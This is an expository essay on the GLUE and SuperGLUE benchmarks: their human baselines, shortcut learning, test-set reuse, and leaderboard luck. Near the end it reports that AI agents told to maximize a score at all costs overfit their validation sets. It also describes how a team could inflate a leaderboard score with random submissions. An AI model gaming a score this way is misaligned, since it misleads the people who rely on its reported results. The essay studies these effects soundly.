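Accounts differ on when a system first passed 89.8 on SuperGLUE. A note on the paper *DeBERTa* (2020) gives December 2020 for Microsoft's model. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and DeBERTa reached 90.3 a day later. Both may be right if the December date refers to a single DeBERTa model, which according to Microsoft scored 89.9, and the January date to a combination of several, which scored 90.3.

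After that, there was little left for SuperGLUE to measure. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* quotes Sam Bowman, who helped make GLUE and SuperGLUE, as saying he saw no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect much further progress. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists a top score of 91.3 by the end of 2022, one point higher than in January 2021.

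### Where the human scores come from

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired workers online and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got less than 65 percent of the practice examples right could not continue. Five workers then labeled each of 500 randomly chosen test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority answer counted. The GLUE organizers scored the answers privately because the website could not score a partial test set.

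The workers averaged 87.1 and beat BigBird on six of the nine tasks. They lost on MRPC, QNLI and QQP. On QQP, the Quora task, they trailed by 13 F1 points. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official QQP labels. The workers had to pick up the labelers' habits from 20 examples, while the models had 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5, by their figures, to 68.5.

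"Human vs. Muppet" calls its estimate of human performance on GLUE conservative, and there is some support for that. In an earlier study, linguistics doctoral students scored 71.3 on CoLA, while the crowdworkers used for the estimate scored 66.4. On examples where all five crowdworkers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5. This second comparison is biased in favor of humans, though, because examples on which five people agree are bound to be ones that people do well on.

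Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and found that it combines results from several methods. The RTE score is the one Nangia and Bowman measured for GLUE. For MultiRC, four native speakers answered all 166 test questions and voted. For WiC, people working alone labeled samples of 100 examples, and the score is the average of their results. The ReCoRD workers earned about $3.60 an hour, while the SuperGLUE team paid $23.75. Some official answers are also wrong. In BoolQ, the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes, although the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

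DeBERTa's half-point lead over the human average would disappear if the human score on just one of the eight tasks were four points higher. Scoring humans by majority vote on WiC might have been enough to put them ahead. The date when a system passed the human score is therefore a poor measure of how fast research was moving. The rise of nearly 20 points on each suite is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the human estimate.

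### Did the suites draw people in?

The claim that a benchmark "drives progress" can mean that more people work on a problem, that their methods improve, or that they can compare their results. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a fashionable benchmark might attract hundreds of teams who make tiny adjustments to the same system.

GLUE was partly meant to draw in researchers from outside the field. In a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman explains that these researchers were increasingly trying new techniques on language tasks, but not always on problems that specialists considered open. GLUE gave them a set of open problems with data, metrics and code. They could enter with any method because the website needed only a file of predictions.

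Wang and colleagues report that the prominent groups behind GPT and BERT used GLUE as a testbed and a showcase. A showcase helps people notice a result, which may bring others into the area, but it doesn't follow that GLUE prompted the work on either model. GPT appeared only about two months after GLUE, so OpenAI must have already been developing it when GLUE came out.

Researchers have also copied the design widely, with suites for Korean, Russian, Bulgarian, Italian and Sinhala, and LexGLUE for English legal texts. Swedish has SuperLim, which includes a dataset made from learner texts. *skLEP* (2025) describes a Slovak suite that, unlike GLUE, makes its test answers public. The paper acknowledges that the answers may end up in training data, but most of the datasets were already public, and nobody has to run the scoring for others.

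One of the latest copies is for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. *LTZGLUE* (Plum, Körner and colleagues, 2026) combines eight tasks and introduces two new language models. Its RTE task shows how much work a copy can take. An earlier team had translated the English data with Google Translate, which made many mistakes. Plum and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the sentences and had a second model rate the results, then dropped nearly a quarter of the pairs. A further check flagged almost 10 percent of the labels as false. ChatGPT had often "corrected" intentional contradictions, and the team had to restore them by hand.

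The copies are good evidence that researchers find the design useful, but weaker evidence that it sped up research, since nobody knows how work on Luxembourgish or Slovak would have gone without them. For a language that had only a handful of scattered datasets, a first common test probably helps anyone who wants to start working on it.

### What studies of benchmark adoption measure

The best quantitative study of how researchers choose datasets is *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). It used data from Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning papers along with their datasets and results. Its analysis of how concentrated dataset use was covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

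For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If *n* is the number of datasets, *x̄* the average number of uses per dataset, and *xᵢ* the number of uses of dataset *i*, then

*G* = ΣᵢΣⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

Koch and colleagues multiply this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if a task has four datasets and papers use them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times, the sum in the numerator is 360. *G* is then 360/800, or 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60.

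That is the median for 2020. With controls for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, the same change would take the four datasets from 54, 24, 13 and 9 uses to 60, 25, 10 and 5. This is a noticeable but not dramatic shift towards the favourites. In language technology the trend was weaker, and its size and even direction depended on how the researchers set up the statistical model.

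The study also found that in most tasks the majority of papers used datasets built for another task, and that a few elite institutions had introduced most of the dominant datasets. So established datasets do direct what people work on. But the study measures how concentrated research is, not how fast it moves, and concentrated work could be faster or slower than scattered work. It also covers the whole field, so it can't isolate the effect of GLUE, which appeared in the middle of the period studied.

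Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. On many of them, scores quickly approached the highest level the benchmark could usefully measure, and many others were never widely used. The second finding matters for Volodina and colleagues, who hope that an open test would bring technologists to learner language. GLUE is one of the successes, so judging the method by GLUE alone would overestimate the effect of publishing a test.

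More recent work has not settled the question. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which studies safety tests for language models, notes that no central record exists of who uses which benchmark. It therefore relies on five indirect measures, such as the number of scientific fields that cite a benchmark's paper, and compares benchmark papers with other papers in the same area. The comparison group is an improvement, but the study still measures adoption rather than the speed of research. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) cites GLUE as an example of how a common task can rapidly focus collective effort, but there is little evidence for any stronger claim.

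### Did methods improve because of GLUE?

Methods improved in these years, but models, training texts and computing budgets all grew at the same time, which makes the benchmarks' effect hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues credit the rise in GLUE scores to this growth as well as to new designs. The central idea, learning from unlabeled text first, was also older than GLUE. GLUE's baselines already included ELMo, which works this way.

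When SuperGLUE launched, BERT++ scored 18.3 points below people. RoBERTa, which came out within a few months of the new suite, closed 13.1 points of that gap. It is largely BERT's design, trained for longer on much more text. SuperGLUE is unlikely to have inspired RoBERTa in that time, but GLUE might have, since RoBERTa competed there too.

Scores also rose on tests outside GLUE and SuperGLUE. Nangia and Bowman note that by May 2019 models built on BERT had nearly matched people on the reading comprehension test SQuAD 2.0, and that BERT beat individual experts on SWAG. If GLUE had been the main cause of this progress, scores should have risen faster on its tasks than on others, and nobody has shown that they did. But SQuAD and SWAG are also public benchmarks, so this comparison can't show whether benchmarks in general speed up research.

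There is a better case for a narrower effect, that GLUE encouraged work on transfer between tasks and that this work raised scores. GLUE included small training sets to reward such transfer. BERT, fine-tuned on each task separately, got 70.1 percent right on RTE. BigBird, which could also draw on the much larger MNLI dataset, got 85.1 percent. RTE alone accounts for about half of BigBird's lead over BERT in the overall score. Other groups used the two-stage training behind BERT++.

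A dominant test can also hold methods back. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an argument that such a test favours methods that already suit its peculiarities. GLUE's short inputs and fixed labels, for example, suit BERT well. Koch and colleagues mention a related complaint that researchers need a top score on an established benchmark to get published, which makes it harder to try ideas that score lower at first.

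Properly testing whether GLUE sped up research would require comparing similar problems with and without a common benchmark over the same years, and no such comparison exists for GLUE. Scores would most likely have risen steeply anyway, because companies had strong reasons to build larger language models. GLUE probably sped up work on transfer between tasks, and it may have drawn attention to the approach sooner.

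### Comparable results

The clearest contribution of GLUE and SuperGLUE was to let researchers compare results. When BERT beat GPT by 7.4 points, both models had been tested on the same questions and scored the same way, and neither team had scored itself. SuperGLUE also let researchers see that a smaller model could outscore a larger one. DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), scored 89.9, while T5, with 11 billion, scored 89.3. Microsoft, which built DeBERTa, attributes this result to three changes in method, including one that represents a word's content and its position separately. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that these changes caused it.

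Much of this advantage has since disappeared because many researchers no longer score their models against the hidden test answers. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports 89.0 on the development set, next to scores copied from the papers on older models. *EmbBERT* (2025) uses the whole development set as its test set. *NeuroAda* (2025) splits the development set, using one part to choose the best version of a model and the other to test it. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) runs each experiment five times on five of the nine tasks and reports the best development score.

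All four call the result GLUE, but the numbers are not comparable with each other or with the leaderboard. Picking the best of five runs makes a system look better than it usually is. Splitting the development set is more careful but leaves very little data. RTE has 277 development examples, so half is about 139, and one answer changes the score by 0.7 points.

### The two suites in 2026

GLUE is now mainly a convenient test for people who develop small models or more efficient ways of fine-tuning. *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026), for example, tests a fine-tuning method on eight of the nine tasks. *NeoBERT* acknowledges that the field has long known GLUE's limitations, but explains that a new model needs a GLUE score for comparison with older models because everyone has used it. SuperGLUE is now used mostly as a template for suites in other languages. CodeSOTA dates the end of active competition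 on the SuperGLUE leaderboard to 2022.

It is unclear whether the two servers still process submissions. The 2026 paper on mixture-of-experts models mentions a "final test submission" but reports only development scores, so it doesn't settle the question. Similar services have closed. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and take no new entries. CodaLab, a platform that hosted many shared tasks, stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026 (Letournel, 2026, *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*). Organizers who want to continue must move to its successor.

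A benchmark with hidden labels needs somebody to maintain its scoring server. If the server shuts down and the organizers don't release the labels, other researchers can still get the test inputs online but can't score a system on them.

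## Did higher scores mean better understanding of language?

Systems got better at language while their GLUE and SuperGLUE scores rose, but the scores overstated how well the systems could work out what a sentence implies. Some of the points came from shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer on most of a dataset but have little to do with the task. Systems pick up these rules from their training data, which researchers call shortcut learning.

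### Guessing the label from one sentence

Crowdworkers wrote sentences for MNLI, the largest entailment task in GLUE, and for SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Each worker read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three new ones, the hypotheses. One hypothesis had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

People who write thousands of these sentences develop habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, that at least three people are on the dock, is vaguer than the premise. The neutral one, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, adds a purpose. The contradiction, that she is not taking money for the sticks, contains "not".

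Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether such habits reveal the label. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35 percent of the time. It labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI examples and 53.9 percent of MNLI examples correctly.

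The clues it used are called annotation artifacts. Length is one of them, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. The instructions to annotators probably caused others. In their example of entailment, the sentence about two dogs running through a field was paired with one that mentioned "animals outdoors", and both words later proved to be strong signs of entailment. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to many other entailment datasets, because an answer should depend on both sentences.

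Gururangan and colleagues then split the MNLI test examples into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems from that time scored 87.6 percent on the easy examples and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. That seems right, but a system that relied only on them would have failed almost all the hard examples, so the best system must have made some use of the premise.

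Artifacts are also hard to remove. If the organizers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead.

### A test set where word overlap fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different shortcut, which uses both sentences but ignores their structure. They suspected that systems trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They distinguished three versions of this rule and wrote a test set, HANS, with many examples where each version fails.

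| Shortcut | The premise supposedly implies | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

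HANS has 30,000 examples, generated from 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer in half of them, and guessing also gets 50 percent. BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI after being fine-tuned on it. On HANS, it got at least 95 percent right where the shortcuts work, but where they fail it got only 16, 4 and 16 percent right for the three shortcuts. It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

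The examples were not unreasonably hard, since three linguists averaged 97 percent on them. Crowdworkers averaged only 76 percent, but they did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked, so the shortcut does not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so a system loses little by adopting it. To test this explanation, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set and trained BERT again. The retrained version got practically everything in HANS right, while its MNLI score went from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. The overlap rule had misled the original version nearly every time, so two systems can get almost the same benchmark score while reaching their answers in different ways.

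The extra training didn't always teach the general rule, either. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis out of the training, BERT got none of them right in testing. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailment".

### How later models fare

These results no longer describe leading models, but a model that learns the task from MNLI can still pick up the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the HANS test with BERT and got even lower scores than the original, and the best method it tried for removing the shortcut helped only partly. Larger models can have the same problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, and they got 39.2 and 45.1 percent right on examples where the shortcuts fail.

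Large language models can also answer from written instructions, with no fine-tuning on the task. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several this way in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, with and without three MNLI examples in the instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers where each shortcut fails.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
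| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 16 | 4 | 16 | McCoy and colleagues |
| BERT, ordinary training | 10 | 1 | 5 | *UNMASK* |
| BERT, best corrective method | 55 | 19 | 35 | *UNMASK* |
| Llama 2 70B, instructions only | 41 | 54 | 35 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B, with three examples | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 100 | 74 | 80 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-4, with three examples | 99 | 71 | 92 | Yuan and colleagues |

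GPT-4 mostly avoided the shortcuts. Llama 2 did much worse after being given three MNLI examples, answering "entailment" almost every time. Both models are now several generations old.

The most recent study is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who deleted words from test examples and checked whether models could still answer. Human readers find many MNLI pairs impossible to label without their nouns. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, dropped only from 87.8 percent to a little over 72. To compare systems, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives,

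*R* = 100 × (*s* − *c*) / (*s*₀ − *c*),

where *s* is the score on the damaged text, *s*₀ the score on the intact text and *c* the score from guessing. For RoBERTa, *R* is 72. For eight large language models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, it ranged from 36 to 70.

A model might do this because it remembers the examples or because the remaining words reveal the label. To separate the two explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. They had some hypotheses written in the style of MNLI and others without its best-known clues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (*R* of 50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words like "not" and "never" were missing, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the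 other pairs. These results point to the clues, since the models could not have remembered the new pairs.

On intact pairs without the clues, however, the models got 93 to 98 percent right, so they can evidently draw the inference when no shortcut is available. The pairs were probably fairly easy, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which the volunteer checkers agreed with the intended label, but a model that depended on artifacts could hardly have scored so high. Readers can't tell from an MNLI score whether a model drew the inference or relied on artifacts.

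### Warning signs inside GLUE

Wang and colleagues knew about artifacts and checked GLUE's diagnostic set for them. They trained two classifiers on hypotheses alone, and these scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent on the set, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The diagnostic set was therefore a fairer test of inference than MNLI, and systems did much worse on it.

By July 2019 the best system had passed the human estimate on GLUE's overall score. On the diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues report 0.42 for systems and 0.80 for people, or 42 and 80 on the scale used earlier. The best original baseline had scored 28, so in about a year systems had closed only about a quarter of the diagnostic gap. Crowdworkers produced the overall human estimate and language researchers the diagnostic one, so the two are not quite comparable, but that can't explain such a large difference. Even on the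 nine main tasks, the best system beat the human estimate on only four.

Systems had improved on double negation, but they still scored below chance on some other patterns. In one of these, negation reverses the usual direction of inference. If someone has set the time of a meeting, they have considered it. With negation, "the time has not been considered" implies "the time has not been set", but not the other way around. A system that has learned only the usual direction will consistently get such pairs wrong, and so do worse than one that guesses.

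On WNLI, the pronoun task, systems scored below chance because memorizing the training set led to wrong answers on the development set. In an invented example, the training set contains the premise "The red box was on top of the blue box, so it had to be moved first" and the hypothesis "The red box had to be moved first", which follows from it. The development set contains the same hypothesis with the premise "The red box was underneath the blue box, so it had to be moved first", from which it does not follow. A system that had memorized the label from the training set would get the development example wrong.

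This accident was useful because it exposed memorization, which would have looked like understanding if the twins had shared a label. Many teams gave up on the task and submitted the most common answer for every test example, which earned them 7.2 points of their overall GLUE score.

### Can a handful of tasks stand for language?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a finite set of tasks can't represent general ability, a problem that better data would not fix, though it could fix artifacts. The paper compares GLUE, and the image collection ImageNet, to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

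Their concern is construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. They object that GLUE's makers chose tasks partly for convenience, without being guided by a theory of language understanding. Pragmatics, or what speakers mean beyond their literal words, is missing. The suites also mix knowledge of English, which carries over from one text to the next, with knowledge of the world, which has no limits. And an average score doesn't show whether a system is good enough for a particular use. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80 percent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Yet Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI".

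Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, wrote with Dahl in 2021 that a benchmark should validly measure ability, but that they knew of "no simple test" for whether one does. Raji and colleagues quote this as evidence that the field neglects the problem.

The argument from finiteness is weaker. Every exam is finite, and a driving test on a few streets is still some evidence of how a person drives on others. But the value of that evidence depends on how the examiners choose the streets, so the complaint that the tasks were chosen for convenience is a strong one. Raji and colleagues also accept that GLUE can show whether a system carries over what it learns among the included tasks, which is much of what GLUE's makers wanted to measure. The dispute is mainly about whether this amounts to "language understanding", and about publicity that assumes it does.

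They want benchmarks for specific, well-described uses rather than a larger suite. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as error analysis and systematic test suites like HANS. They also suggest measuring what a ranking by accuracy leaves out, including energy use and memory requirements, and cite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) on memory. For example, DeBERTa and T5 had similar SuperGLUE scores, but the much larger T5 costs more to run.

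### Adversarial and refreshed test sets

Others have responded by building tests that are harder to pass with shortcuts. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), released in 2020, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. This helped considerably. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that, without nouns, systems that answer directly kept only 14 to 29 percent of their above-chance performance on ANLI, far less than on MNLI. But some clues remained, since a classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 42 to 43 percent right, where guessing gets a third.

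When annotators write a test to fool a particular model, the test contains whatever that model found difficult. Its scores are a poor measure of how often a system fails in ordinary use, and they may be unfair to that model.

Replacing old test questions with new ones also helps against contamination. But someone has to keep writing them, and if the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones, scores from different years are no longer comparable, which would lose GLUE's clearest benefit. Language models can write questions cheaply, but their writing has predictable patterns too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often guess the label from a machine-written hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so using several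 models to write questions may not help much.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

By 2026 the leading models had little trouble with tasks like GLUE's, and some researchers had shifted from studying what models can do to studying how reliably they do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one question and three close variants.

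The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen tries in all. On this measure the five averaged 86 percent. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, dropped from 91.2 percent on one try to 63.0 percent.

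The second measure is very strict. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times, so a family of four questions has 24 runs. A model that makes one mistake in those runs is right 95.8 percent of the time, but its score for the family is one third, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six runs on the missed question avoid the mistake. Some drop was therefore inevitable. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all sixteen tries right (four on each question) only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions.

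Most of the mistakes had little to do with language. Misreading an image accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict measure. The mistakes closest to shortcut learning made up 8 percent of the wrong answers and occurred when a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose crucial detail had been changed.

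Like ANLI, the exam leans towards questions that are hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. It is also unclear how people would do on the strict measure, because nobody asked them each question sixteen times. Four people tried one question from each family, once each, and averaged 90.8 percent, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try.

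## How long can an open test set be trusted?

Any shortcuts in a test set are there from the day it is released, but even a sound test set can become less reliable over time, in two ways that call for different remedies. Teams that use it repeatedly may fit their systems to its particular examples, and the examples may end up in models' training data, which is called contamination. Repeated use has done less damage than it could in theory, but contamination can make a model's score meaningless after a single training run.

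### How far off can a score be?

A test score is an estimate of a system's true accuracy, which is its accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples of the same kind. Suppose a team settles on one system before it knows any test results, and the test set has *n* randomly drawn examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most

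2 × exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

If the team settles on *k* systems in advance and submits them all, the chance that at least one score misses by that much can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). To keep this risk down to *δ*, set the expression equal to *δ* and solve for *ε*:

*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

SuperGLUE allows six submissions a month, or 72 a year. For WSC, with 146 test examples and *δ* = 0.05, ln(2 × 72 / 0.05) is about 7.97. Dividing by 2 × 146 gives 0.0273, whose square root is 0.165. With 95 percent probability, all 72 scores are therefore within 16.5 points of their true values.

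| Submissions, all fixed in advance | WSC (146 examples) | BoolQ (3,245 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 72 | 16.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 7,200 (a hundred teams for a year) | 20.7 points | 4.4 points |

The size of the test set matters far more than the number of submissions, *k*, because *k* appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. The bound is also cautious, giving 11.2 points for a single WSC submission, while the usual margin of error is at most about 8.

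### Teams that react to their scores

In practice, teams look at their scores, change something and submit again, rather than settling on all 72 systems in advance. The bound then no longer holds, because each new system depends on the test set through the earlier scores, each of which reveals a little about the hidden answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a team could raise its score without reading the questions. On a yes-or-no task, the team submits many random lists of answers and keeps only those that score above 50 percent. For each question, it then chooses the answer that most of the kept lists give. Each kept list is right slightly more often than not, so the majority is right considerably more often.

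On a test with 146 questions, this team would score about 65 percent with 72 random lists and over 90 percent with a thousand, although its true accuracy is 50 percent. If it had fixed a thousand systems in advance, the bound on the error would have been 19 points. In general, with *k* lists and *n* questions, the error from this attack grows with √(*k*/*n*), while the error for *k* fixed systems grows only with √(ln *k*/*n*). Submission limits help, since one SuperGLUE account would need almost 14 years to submit a thousand lists.

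### The Ladder, step by step

Blum and Hardt's remedy, which gave their paper its name, limits what a team learns from each submission. The organizers choose a step size, for example one point. For every submission, the server then does the following:

1. It calculates the score but doesn't show it.
2. It compares the score with the best one it has shown this team so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, it shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and this becomes the team's best.
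4. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

| Submission | Actual score | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 71 |

The team can't tell that its second system beat its first, or that its third was worse. Someone who submits random lists learns almost nothing, because each improvement raises the score that the next submission has to beat. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in a team's best score grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whatever the team does.

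The Ladder also has a version that sets the step size automatically, since a good one is hard to guess. It compares the new system with the previous best on the same examples and shows the new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. In a test on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, this version changed only a few places in the top ten. So the Ladder did little harm to an honest competition, but this test can't show that it prevents overfitting, because there was hardly any in that contest.

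A team can get more feedback from the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set would have to grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. The Ladder also can't make up for a small test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that reveals only whether a submission beat the previous best. With 5,000 examples and at most 50 submissions, they can guarantee the seventh improved score to within 4.7 points. With 146 examples, the same formula gives a margin of 27.5 points.

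### Why reuse has done so little damage

These are worst cases, and real competitions look much better. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred Kaggle contests. Each had a public ranking that teams could watch throughout and a final ranking based on separate test data that the organizers used only once. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

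*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. Slight differences between the new and old images are a likelier explanation than overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, yet they lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the order of the models hardly changed.

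There is now similar evidence for three GLUE tasks. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight language models on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, using test sets they made from GLUE's labeled data. In each of 30 runs, they tried 30 settings and chose the best one using either separate validation data or, against the usual rule, the test data. Tuning on the test data inflated scores, but often by less than other sources of chance, such as how the data was split. When every model was tuned this way, the ranking stayed nearly the same. A model tuned on the test data still has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't, and 30 settings is a modest search.

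Bertran and colleagues suggest why reusing a test set is often harmless. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including the sentiment task SST-2, and check their progress on a validation set. A fresh agent given only a 32-token summary of the winning strategy (tokens are words or parts of words) could largely reproduce the result. A description that short, such as a choice of model and a few training settings, can hold little information about the quirks of particular examples.

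The agents overfit more when they could see the validation examples and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. Low overfitting in the past therefore depended partly on researchers' goals, and it is less reassuring about a team that cares only about its rank.

### Luck at the top of the table

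Even if nobody overfits, the leader's score is probably too high. When many similar systems compete, the winner was probably lucky with the questions. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the systems again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, 173 systems had entered and two shared the lead at 79.2 percent. The researchers estimate this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

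Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this excess, because it comes from chance. Small leads lower on the leaderboard are no more reliable. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 of the leads were too small to be statistically convincing.

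### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A company can exploit this kind of luck by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accuse several companies of doing so on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Chance still affects these ratings, even though the site has no fixed test set that could become less reliable with reuse.

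The organizers, now called Arena, disputed most of the findings.

| Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs none. | Every developer may test several versions if there is capacity. Large labs simply build more models. |
| In a simulation, private testing adds a lot to the best rating. The paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. | The result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks with new votes. |
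| Two identical copies of one model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. | The margins of error overlap. |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. | ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, and a language model judges the answers, so it isn't representative of Arena. |
| Google received about 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. | Open models have a share of 40.9 percent. |

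The two sides nearly agree on open models' share of the data. Singh and colleagues count 41 fully open-source models with 8.9 percent of it. Adding the open-weight models, which anyone can download, brings the total to 38.6 percent.

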